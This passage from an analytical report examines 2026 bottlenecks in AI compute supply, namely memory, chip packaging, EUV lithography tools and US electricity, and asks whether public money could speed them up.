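Two weeks later, on 28 October 2026, SK Hynix said that its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold out through 2029. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that this included both signed contracts and purchases that customers were still negotiating. Signed long-term contracts with 14 customers covered over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028, a more conservative figure than the roughly 70% that Han reported earlier for the large South Korean makers. Customers were asking for more than twice what SK Hynix could supply.

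Two things make the claim more credible. The contracts include deposits, so it is expensive to order memory and then not take it. Some customers are also redesigning products to use less memory. SK Hynix said these customers were asking for shorter HBM stacks so that they could build more AI processors from the same amount of memory. They would have no reason to do that if they were only padding their orders.

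SK Hynix, however, is leaving room for demand to fall short. It will put up the shells of new factories early, but open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand appears, so it could stop installing them if AI spending fell. "Sold out through 2029" is therefore better read as a forecast backed by contracts for about half of the output.

Packaging is the only component whose supply trend reversed within the year. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues called CoWoS "tight but easing", since other companies could take on some of the work. But Wei complained in July that packaging was tight, and in September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging and wafers were both still in short supply. This may be because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it expects to make, as Chiam and colleagues noted, to avoid leaving packaging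 lines idle. When TSMC found ways to make more wafers than planned, packaging would have run short again. Public money spent on packaging in March 2026 might have looked wasteful at the time but useful by autumn.

### Was private money ever the limit?

Opponents of a national project assume that private investors already supply all the money AI can use. This is plainly true of the companies that make scarce components. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, twice its full-year capital budget. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026 and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Much of the money for shareholders comes from one-off gains on a stake in Kioxia, another memory maker. Neither company is holding back for lack of cash,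 so a grant would speed them up only if it changed their view of the risk.

In the second half of 2025 OpenAI signed a series of very large contracts for compute, and investors began to doubt that it could pay for them. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which were building data centers for it, fell sharply. Patel says that for about four months suppliers told OpenAI they would not sign new deals because it didn't have the money. The exact length is uncertain because no other source confirms it and Patel's firm does business with many of the companies involved.

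The doubts ended when OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026. According to Patel, suppliers then said they had believed in the company all along. Renting a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $10–13 billion a year, so that sum would pay for 8 to 11 gigawatts for a year. OpenAI was using 2 to 2.5 gigawatts at the time.

Lack of financing limited OpenAI in those months, and a government guarantee could have removed that limit. It is much less clear that the guarantee would have given the world more compute. AI chip designers were already using nearly all the HBM that manufacturers could make, so the chips OpenAI couldn't order went to other buyers. A guarantee would have changed who got those chips, but it could have increased total compute only later, by getting work started on data centers that would open in 2026 or 2027.

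Anthropic deliberately bought less compute than it could have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained that the company could go bankrupt if it signed large compute contracts and revenue then grew more slowly than expected. Revenue then grew much faster than planned. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues think it would have added more with more compute. It had to pay smaller cloud companies more for capacity at short notice, or let the big cloud companies serve its models in return for a share of the revenue.

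Anthropic raised $30 billion in early 2026 and caught up quickly. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Its caution slowed its growth somewhat in early 2026, but it chose to limit its risk even though investors were eager to fund it. Public money alone would not have solved that problem, but a government promise to take over unwanted contracts might have led Anthropic to sign more of them.

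Google had plenty of money and planned to invest about $180 billion in 2026, but Patel thinks it saw the demand too late. Nvidia had placed non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did, so it secured most of TSMC's N3 capacity for AI chips. Google's managers reacted only after use of its own models took off in late 2025. By then TSMC had promised the wafers to other customers, so Google's money did not make up for the delay.

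Capital became less plentiful in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings to keep building at the same rate. AI shares fell in autumn. By late October SK Hynix had lost just over half of its mid-year value, and it postponed the stock market listing of its American subsidiary Solidigm. Ganglani attributes the fall to worries that AI investments would not pay off and that delays in building data centers would slow spending.

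A physical shortage can become a financial one. If a data center opens six months late, it earns nothing during the delay, but its owner still owes interest on the debt. If lenders respond by charging more, money and hardware can be short at the same time.

Orders had not weakened by the end of October. An analyst on TSMC's October call asked about "recent funding problems" among other risks, but TSMC left its capital budget unchanged and forecast that revenue would rise by another 14% in the fourth quarter. Suppliers' orders are a late indicator because customers sign for capacity years ahead and may keep taking deliveries after their own funding has weakened. The clearest early warning of a crash would be suppliers turning away a large developer that wants to sign, as happened in late 2025.

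### Growth during the shortages

Despite these shortages, AI compute grew very fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers in volume.

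The shortages probably account for part of the drop from 6 to 2.5, but these figures can't show how much, because growth was likely to slow anyway. Much of the growth in 2023 came from the arrival of a new chip, the H100, in a market that had been small, and no industry keeps growing sixfold for long.

The growth in AI computing capacity came from both higher spending and better chips. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance every year. If the capacity sold grew 2.5-fold each year, spending on chips must have grown by only about 70% a year after inflation, with better chips supplying the rest. A government that bought more chips would add to the spending, but it would do little in the short run to improve the chips, because that depends on new designs and manufacturing processes that companies began years earlier.

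Single suppliers could grow faster than the industry. Shipments of Google's TPUs, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful models. The chips were made on N3, the process that TSMC described as in short supply. Google had probably secured most of those wafers a year earlier, when it finally placed its large orders.

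Output of AI hardware kept rising during the shortage, but demand grew even faster. SK Hynix's figures allow a rough estimate of the resulting delay. If its customers really want twice the memory they can get, and if compute doubles every nine months, then the memory shortage puts them about nine months behind where they would like to be. This is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because customers probably overstate what they need, and with twice the memory they would soon run out of N3 wafers or packaging.

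## Engineering estimates: how fast chip and memory output can grow

Suppliers can close that gap only as fast as the slowest step of production allows. A chipmaker with a working factory can turn a bare wafer into a finished AI chip within a year. Building a new factory takes several years, and the companies that make its machines can need even longer to expand.

In the table below, the times for factories and data centers come from Patel, and the time for EUV tools comes from TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The figure for packaging equipment is based on trade reports from 2026. The times for wafers and memory stacks are industry rules of thumb.

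| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Build a chip factory, including its cleanroom | 2–3 years |
| Receive an EUV tool after ordering it | more than 1 year |
| Receive packaging equipment after ordering it | 6–9 months |
| Process a leading-edge wafer | 3–4 months |
| Process memory wafers and stack them into HBM | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | under 1 year (8 months at Amazon's fastest) |

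Some of these periods overlap. The wait for an EUV tool adds no delay if the chipmaker orders it during the factory's construction. But ASML ships each tool in pieces on several planes, and engineers must then reassemble and retest it at the customer's site. A company that decided in December 2026 to build a factory on bare ground would probably get its first finished AI chips between mid-2029 and mid-2030.

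### Why cleanroom space comes first

Chipmakers process wafers in cleanrooms, sealed halls where fans replace all the air about every three seconds because a few stray particles can ruin a chip. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for N3 wafers for two years because it had no floor space for more machines. TSMC had cash, but it couldn't install more machines until it had built more cleanroom space.

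Memory makers had the same problem, and money would have helped while they weren't building factories. They stopped building in the slump of early 2023, when they held 31 weeks of inventory, according to TechInsights. Then came AI models that reason at length, which needed much more memory. Patel says that about a year passed before memory prices reflected this need, and another three to six months before the makers started to build. Since the factories take about two years, he expects little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. CSIS likewise doubts that SK Hynix's new plants will ease the shortage before late 2027.

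By Patel's account, new memory supply lags the need for it by more than three years, and construction accounts for only the last two. Suppliers spent the first 15 to 18 months waiting for evidence that demand would last. A government guarantee made in 2024 to buy memory might have saved much of that time, but one made in December 2026 can't, because the makers are already building.

Money can still buy existing cleanrooms. Micron bought a factory in Taiwan from a company that made older kinds of chip. A TD Cowen analyst quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* says TSMC is converting some of its 28-nanometer space to N3. Reusing cleanrooms is faster than building new ones, but it reduces the supply of older chips, some of which AI servers also need.

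A more aggressive builder might also save some time on construction. Patel thinks Elon Musk, who wants a factory that processes a million wafers a month, could build a cleanroom in one to two years. But he doubts Musk could learn to make leading-edge chips nearly as quickly, because that depends on knowledge that TSMC has built up over decades and that even Intel and Samsung have struggled to match.

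### Moving existing output to AI

Until new cleanrooms open, AI developers can get more chips mainly by taking factory output from other customers. The easiest source of N3 wafers is smartphone production, which Chiam and colleagues expected to use about 437,000 in 2026. The table repeats their 5% and 25% cases and adds Google's TPUs and data center capacity. The last column uses Patel's estimate that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 N3 wafers.

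| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | N3 wafers | Extra Rubin processors | Or extra Google TPU v7 chips | Data center capacity filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 gigawatts |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 2 gigawatts |

Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, so even the extreme case would increase that by only about a tenth.

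Memory is harder to transfer because HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues expected this ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. They calculated that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers would yield only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM, so HBM output would rise by 20–27%. Chiam and colleagues forecast a smaller fall in device sales, of 10–15%. A 10% fall would raise HBM output by about 8–11%.

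Even this overstates the relief. Memory makers had probably already planned for a 10–15% fall in device sales, so their forecasts of AI supply included some of the freed wafers. AI servers also use more and more ordinary memory. Each of Nvidia's Vera processors, which manage the Rubin chips, comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor.

Consumer sales may fall further than that. Also in March 2026, Patel said that smartphone sales might drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million that year. But most of the lost sales would be of cheap phones, which contain little memory.

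Extra money can speed up the switch of wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. Ordinary memory became so expensive in early 2026 that makers could earn as much from it as from HBM, or more, so they no longer had a financial reason to switch unless buyers offered more than the contract price for HBM. A government that paid more could get additional HBM within about half a year, but this would make ordinary memory even scarcer for everyone else, including the operators of AI servers.

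Chip designers can also try to use fewer scarce parts. Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would give them more bits per wafer, but ordinary DRAM is far too slow for most AI work. A stack of HBM4 moves about 2.5 terabytes per second across 11–13 millimeters of a chip's edge. DDR5, a type of ordinary DRAM, moves only 64–128 gigabytes per second across the same width, 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would be idle most of the time. A developer could sell a slower and cheaper service this way, but Patel notes that customers have shown little interest in slow models.

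Older manufacturing processes are a more promising source of spare capacity. Patel's interviewer suggested making AI chips on 7-nanometer lines, since Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 has nearly a third of the raw speed of its much newer B100 at the same numerical precision. Patel answered that raw speed understates the gap, because a large model runs on many chips at once and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips. He says Nvidia's Blackwell generation outperforms the earlier Hopper generation by about 20 times when running two recent Chinese models at a fixed speed, although its raw speed is only two or three times higher.

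That example is weak because Blackwell and Hopper use the same class of manufacturing process. Most of the twentyfold gain must have come from better chip design, software and networking, and engineers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometer chip. Patel accepts this and thinks companies may eventually do it if compute becomes valuable enough. Designing such a chip would take time, and its owner would pay more for electricity.

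Running AI chips at higher power could also increase the output from each wafer. The chips draw about one watt per square millimeter of silicon. Patel estimates that doubling this, with more elaborate cooling, might yield about 20% more output per wafer. For a developer that could find the extra electricity, that would be a larger gain than moving a quarter of all phone wafers to AI.

Packaging is the most flexible step because several companies can do it and the equipment arrives within months. TSMC has sent work to the Taiwanese company ASE, and Nvidia used the American company Amkor to package H200 chips for China. Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's alternative, EMIB, for some of their AI chips. A packaging shortage is therefore unlikely to last as long as a cleanroom shortage, unless demand keeps growing faster than the packagers expect.

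### A rough bound on supply elasticity

The lead times allow a rough estimate of how strongly memory output can respond to price. By Patel's figures, the price of ordinary memory roughly tripled, from $3–4 a gigabyte to about $12. If the higher price led makers to produce 10% more within a year than they otherwise would have, the one-year supply elasticity would be about 0.09. A 20% increase would give 0.17. Makers that can't add cleanrooms would struggle to achieve even 20%, so an elasticity of around 0.1 seems realistic for the first year.

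After three years the response could be much larger, because factories started when the price rose would have opened. But even if output were then twice what suppliers had previously planned, which is very optimistic, a lasting tripling of the price would imply an elasticity of only about 0.6. An elasticity of 1 after three years, as in the earlier illustration, may therefore be too high for memory.

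The same calculation doesn't work for N3 wafers because TSMC rations them instead of charging what customers would pay. The supply of N3 wafers to AI companies is clearly more elastic than the total supply, since TSMC can convert machines from other processes and favor AI customers over phone makers. That extra elasticity shrinks as AI's share of N3 wafers rises. If the share reaches 86% in 2027, as forecast, little capacity would be left to transfer.

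### How many EUV tools a gigawatt needs

Chipmakers will have more floor space from about 2028, and Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit then. To support this, he calculates that filling one gigawatt of data center capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.

Lithography tools print the circuit pattern on each wafer one layer at a time. An N3 wafer has about 70 such layers, of which about 20 need EUV light. That gives

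55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million EUV passes

The 5-nanometer and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. An EUV tool processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so in one year it can make

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives about 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Adding one gigawatt every year requires keeping that many tools busy all year.

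Memory would take about 780,000 of the 2 million passes, or roughly two-fifths, even if each 5-nanometer wafer needed 20. Each memory wafer needs only four or five passes, but there are three times as many memory wafers as N3 wafers. Makers of processors and memory therefore compete for the same machines.

At $300–400 million each, the 3.5 tools cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. Each tool supports around $14 billion of new data center capacity a year and can stay in use for a decade. Spending another $1.2 billion on tools wouldn't by itself produce another gigawatt, because chipmakers also need the rest of the factory. EUV lithography makes up only about 28% of the cost of an N3 wafer, and a smaller share for memory. If ASML doubled its prices, the gigawatt would cost only about 2.4% more, so the price of EUV tools isn't stopping anyone from buying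 more of them.

Patel also estimated the industry's limit for 2030. Chipmakers had 250–300 EUV tools in early 2026. If ASML delivered 70 that year, 80 the next and about 100 a year by 2030, chipmakers would have around 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, these could support 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year if chipmakers used them only for AI. Sam Altman wants OpenAI alone to add about 52 gigawatts a year by then, roughly a quarter of the total.

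### Why ASML cannot expand quickly

ASML assembles its EUV tools in the Netherlands from parts that few other companies could make. Cymer, a subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, which fires a laser three times at each of a stream of tiny tin droplets to make them give off EUV light. The tool also moves the wafer and the stencil of the circuit pattern in opposite directions, accelerating each at about nine times the force of gravity, and must keep them aligned to within a few nanometers.

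The German company Zeiss makes the optics, which are probably the hardest part to expand. Patel says each tool has about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people who do this work. It can build the complete optical columns at only two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. ASML acknowledges in its annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits how many tools ASML can make.

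Zeiss's latest expansion shows how slowly this capacity grows. The company broke ground at Oberkochen in May 2022, and staff moved into the first finished building, an office block, in July 2026 (Evertiq, *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets*, 2026). The production buildings will follow in stages. A Zeiss executive has said the company can expand further if necessary (van Gerven, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, 2026). Van Gerven adds that the mirrors take months to make and that Zeiss has held up production of EUV tools before.

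Suppliers also remember the last bust. At the height of the pandemic boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand, so it planned a large expansion that it could activate when needed. It still expected a severe shortage of its tools in 2023. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* instead predicted that supply would catch up that year, as chipmakers cut their budgets and left machines idle. The memory glut of 2023 showed how quickly a chip shortage can become a surplus.

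According to Patel, this experience makes each company in the chain plan for less growth than its customer does. Suppose Nvidia plans for 10% less than AI developers request, and TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each plan for 10% less than the company before them. These modest cuts would compound, and Zeiss would prepare for about a third less than AI developers want.

### ASML's plans have already grown

Patel expected ASML to make only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. ASML exceeded that forecast within months. The April figures below come from a news report reposted on SemiWiki, the July figures from Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and the October update from Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

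| Date | EUV tools in 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (Patel) | 70 | 80 | not given; a little over 100 by 2030 |
| April 2026 (ASML) | 60 | 80 | not given |
| July 2026 (ASML) | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study |
| October 2026 (ASML) | no new figure | about 85 | more than 110, under study |

ASML found a way to grow this much without building a new cleanroom. It is cutting the time to build and test a tool from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by simplifying the tests. At that speed, the same floor space can produce about 40% more tools. ASML is also converting research space to production, which may slow its work on future tools.

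Capacity grows faster than the number of tools. ASML plans to deliver 30% more tools in 2027 than in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the 2027 tools would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries, because the newer models are faster. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up tools already in factories. Patel left these gains out of his calculation for simplicity, so his estimate of 200 gigawatts a year is probably too low.

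Demand has grown faster still. In July, ASML said its plans matched what customers wanted. By October, it no longer expected to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. TD Cowen's analyst estimated that TSMC might get 38 of the about 45 EUV tools it wanted for 2027. If these reports are right, tools may run short about a year earlier than Patel predicted. The tool shortage would also overlap with the cleanroom shortage, since chipmakers wouldn't want so many tools for 2027 unless they expected to have room for them.

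### How firm the EUV limit is

Predictions of a hard limit on AI compute have a poor record. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, and data center builders who couldn't get grid power or large gas turbines turned to other kinds of generator. The forecasters were right about the shortages but underestimated how many ways there were around them.

Production of EUV tools is harder to expand because only ASML makes them and there is no good substitute. Some companies are trying to produce suitable light with particle accelerators, but these are enormous and would be hard to build in quantity. Patel expects China to have working EUV tools by 2030 but not to make many of them, since ASML needed five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. A new design called 3D DRAM would yield far more memory from each EUV pass. Memory makers plan to introduce it around the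 end of the decade or soon after, but would have to refit their factories first.

The limit restricts how fast output can grow but doesn't cap it at a fixed level. A rough calculation suggests it would start to matter for AI companies between 2028 and 2030. They were adding 20–30 gigawatts a year in early 2026, which takes 70–105 EUV tools, or about a quarter to a third of those in use. ASML's deliveries and upgrades might raise the industry's total EUV capacity by about 30% a year. Suppose AI's demand for wafers grows by 70% a year, in line with recent growth in spending on AI chips, and phones, computers and other products keep 40% of the capacity. AI companies could then keep increasing their share for two to four years. After that, their supply of wafers could grow only about 30% a year.

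This fits Patel's view that EUV becomes the main limit in 2028 or 2029. Total compute would still grow faster than the number of wafers, because each new generation of chips delivers more performance per wafer. The date depends heavily on demand. If AI spending fell sharply, as chip spending did in 2023, ASML could have idle capacity.

### What a large early payment could change

A grant to ASML would probably pay for expansion that the company was already planning. ASML (2026) reported €7.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, after buying back about €1.1 billion of its own shares in three months. Dassen said in July that the company was preparing for 110 tools in 2028, although it didn't yet have orders for all of them.

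A payment could more easily change who gets the tools. Patel suggested that someone offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV tools in two years, ahead of other customers, though he doubted that ASML would accept. A government might find this attractive for a national project, since ten tools could make the chips for about three new gigawatts a year. Other chipmakers would get ten fewer tools unless the offer persuaded ASML to build more. ASML needed little persuasion by October 2026, because some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

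More money can do little to shorten the months it takes to make a mirror or the years it takes to train an optics specialist. It would also have little effect on how many cleanrooms open before 2029. Builders can work extra shifts, but chipmakers already have a strong incentive to pay for those shifts because they have large profits at stake.

Money has more effect on capacity for 2029 and later, because suppliers are deciding now whether to build it. For example, a government could pay a chipmaker to build more empty cleanrooms, like those SK Hynix is planning, than the chipmaker considers prudent. It could then respond to the next rise in demand two to three years sooner. ASML's history supports this approach. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, the reserve capacity that ASML planned after the pandemic shortage went unused for years,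 but it is a large part of the reason output can rise so quickly now.

The same reasoning applies to Zeiss and to the smaller companies that supply it and ASML. They receive demand forecasts that several customers have already lowered, and they would be left with expensive, specialized workshops if the boom ended. ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but it can't finish tools there without optics from Zeiss. A government promise to cover part of the cost of idle optics capacity in the early 2030s could lead Zeiss to start another building now. If that building took as long as the one in Oberkochen, it would open in late 2030 or early 2031.

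## Construction records: how fast electricity can be added

Even if chipmakers expanded faster than expected, AI developers would still need electricity to run the extra chips. Builders can finish a data center in under a year, but a new grid connection can take several years. American builders increasingly avoid that wait by generating power on site. This costs more, but many are willing to pay because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute. Permits, pipelines and local opposition are harder to overcome with money.

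### What a data center needs before it can run

Besides power plants and lines, a data center needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage and switchgear cuts the current if something fails. The builder also needs state or local permission, and a site that generates its own power from gas needs an air permit and a pipeline. Cooling and electrical losses add to the load, so Patel estimates that a site with one gigawatt of chips draws about 1.2–1.3 gigawatts.

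The wait for the main equipment has roughly doubled. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis study, put it at three to four years for gas turbines and for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, compared with about 18 months in the past. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, use data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, for the time that new power plants take to join the grid. The permit and pipeline examples in the table come from Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*

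| Step | Typical time in the United States |
|---|---|
| Receive a gas turbine after ordering it | 3–4 years; some makers have no free slots before 2030 |
| Receive a power plant transformer | 3–4 years |
| Plan and build a large, efficient gas plant | 4–6 years |
| Bring a new power plant online after requesting a grid connection | up to 5 years |
| Connect a very large data center to the grid | several years; some dates have slipped from 2027 to 2029 |
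| Get an air permit for on-site gas turbines | often a year or more |
| Get a standard air permit for fuel cells in Texas | under 4 weeks in one case |
| Approve and build a 13-mile gas pipeline in Louisiana | 19 months |

Some of these steps overlap, but one late item can delay a whole site. Utilities have promised a data center 500 megawatts for 2027 and later moved the date to 2029 because they couldn't get transformers or circuit breakers in time. They often pay no penalty for the delay, even when the customer has committed billions of dollars.

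The grid is also running out of spare generating capacity. Grid operators count only the output they can rely on from a power plant when supply is tightest, so a solar farm counts for much less than its maximum output. On this measure, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add about 15 gigawatts a year, rising to more than 20 by 2030, while data center builders add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, has already fallen about 6.5 gigawatts short of its target for 2027–28.

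Speculative requests make the queues longer. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, consider about 311 gigawatts of data center demand there to come from phantom projects. Engineers still have to study these requests, which delays the real ones. A new Texas law discourages speculative requests by requiring developers to show that they control the land and to pay at least $100,000 for the study.

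### How builders bypass the grid

A data center can run on its own generators, either permanently or until it is connected to the grid. Large turbines are hard to get, but builders have several alternatives. These costs and waiting times come from Pandey and colleagues (December 2025), except the cost of the large plant, which comes from the interview with Patel.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Time |
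|---|---|---|
| Large gas plant with a second, steam-driven turbine | about $1,500 | 4–6 years |
| Small industrial gas turbine | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Turbine adapted from a jet engine | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months, plus 2–4 weeks to install |
| Piston engine running on gas | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months; the larger ones take up to 10 months to install |
| Fuel cell, which makes electricity from gas without burning it | $3,000–4,000 | a few weeks to install |

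Builders can also rent generators mounted on trucks, which takes weeks if any are available.

An off-grid power plant needs much more generating capacity than its computers use. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment and 2.3 gigawatts of gas engines. Most of the difference covers cooling on hot days, and the rest provides spare engines for breakdowns and maintenance. The generators must also handle sudden changes in demand when thousands of chips start and stop work at the same time. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, demand jumped by 10–20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth out these changes.

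Data centers can also get a grid connection sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is strained. Under rules that ERCOT's board approved in June 2026, a 150-megawatt data center could connect at full size if it let ERCOT cut its use to 100 megawatts when lines were overloaded. A 1,000-megawatt campus with its own generators could connect if it never drew more than 100 megawatts from the grid.

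Such agreements could in principle free a lot of power, because utilities build grids for a few very hot days and leave much of the capacity idle the rest of the year. Patel thinks batteries and rarely used power plants could cover those peaks and free about 20% of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts, for data centers, though he admits the regulation would be difficult. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible use could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect slow adoption.

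The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises on energy policy, has made a similar argument for the whole world. Its *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centers, are stuck in connection queues. It estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. If so, much of the delay comes from how operators use the grid, which a larger construction budget would not change.

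### Time saved and cost at three sites

In Memphis, xAI built Colossus 1, with 100,000 AI chips, in four months by renting truck-mounted turbines and engines. It bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, it had installed about 200 megawatts of cooling by 22 August, five and a half months later, a stage that took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months to reach.

On-site power doesn't explain all nine months saved, because xAI also started with an existing building. Installed cooling doesn't prove that the site had 200 megawatts of electricity, either. xAI also benefited from lenient regulation. It put the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent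 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines.

At the prices in the table, such a plant would cost roughly $1.8–2.4 billion. A cloud company can earn $10–12 million a year from each megawatt of AI capacity, so running the first 200 megawatts, a sixth of the plant's output, nine months earlier would bring in $1.5–1.8 billion. That revenue would cover most of the plant's cost, before subtracting the cost of the chips.

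Crusoe installed ten gas turbines, totaling 360 megawatts, at a campus it built in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI. Once the site has enough grid power, the turbines can serve as backup, so Crusoe doesn't need diesel generators. The turbines probably cost $540–720 million, around $180–360 million more than the same capacity in diesel generators, which cost about $1 million per megawatt. If the turbines let 200 megawatts of computers start early, one or two months of revenue from those computers would cover the difference.

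**Shackelford County, Texas.** OpenAI and Oracle ordered the 2.3-gigawatt on-site power plant in October 2025, and by September 2026 the campus was about to start operating. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant typically costs $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. That would be $7 billion here, roughly a tenth of the $70 billion or so that a campus of this size costs in all. Grid connections for comparable sites often slip towards 2030, so on-site power may have saved the companies several years.

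All three cases overstate the extra cost of avoiding the grid, because grid customers also pay for power plants through their bills.

### The dispute over whether power limits AI

SemiAnalysis thinks money can solve the American power problem. In the March 2026 interview, Patel accepted that only three companies make the largest gas turbines, but he counted 16 suppliers of gas-powered equipment. By September, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 that had won large orders for off-grid data centers. Patel also argues that a company that urgently needs compute would hardly notice higher electricity prices. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and doubling the price of electricity would raise that to only $1.50.

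The IEA is more pessimistic. In its November 2026 outlook, it expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, with late grid connections and shortages of power equipment holding back growth (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The IEA also counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, similar to Britain's peak demand (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). It had already explained in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that it had barely changed its 2030 forecast despite the surge in investment, because of shortages in both energy and technology supply chains.

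SemiAnalysis forecasts much more growth than the IEA. It expects American builders to add 21 gigawatts of data centers in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. If the yearly additions rise evenly, they will total about 180 gigawatts from 2026 to 2029. Even at half capacity, these data centers would use about 780 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to add only about 500 terawatt-hours a year.

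The IEA's figure looks low. Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year, but data centers' electricity use grew by almost 20% in 2025, before much of the recent investment could have affected it. The SemiAnalysis forecast depends on builders turning a very large number of orders into working power plants. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site equipment to power AI, but expect on-site plants to supply only about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis cites the expansion so far as evidence that builders can manage without the grid, but the grid has powered most of it.

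### Announced dates and actual dates

The dates when sites receive power are a better measure than orders of how fast electricity can be added. *America's Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* (Blunt, 2026) reported in June that delays were getting worse because of equipment backlogs, permit fights and limited power. Tom's Hardware described satellite evidence of possible delays at 40% of AI sites, which the companies denied. One widely quoted analysis found that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026 were under construction.

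Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that such counts include projects that never had financing, equipment or a realistic date. They say that two large cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts, and that their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months for the largest cloud companies' own sites. But SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has an interest in defending it. A stable forecast also doesn't prove that sites opened when their owners had promised.

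Its records of individual sites are more informative.

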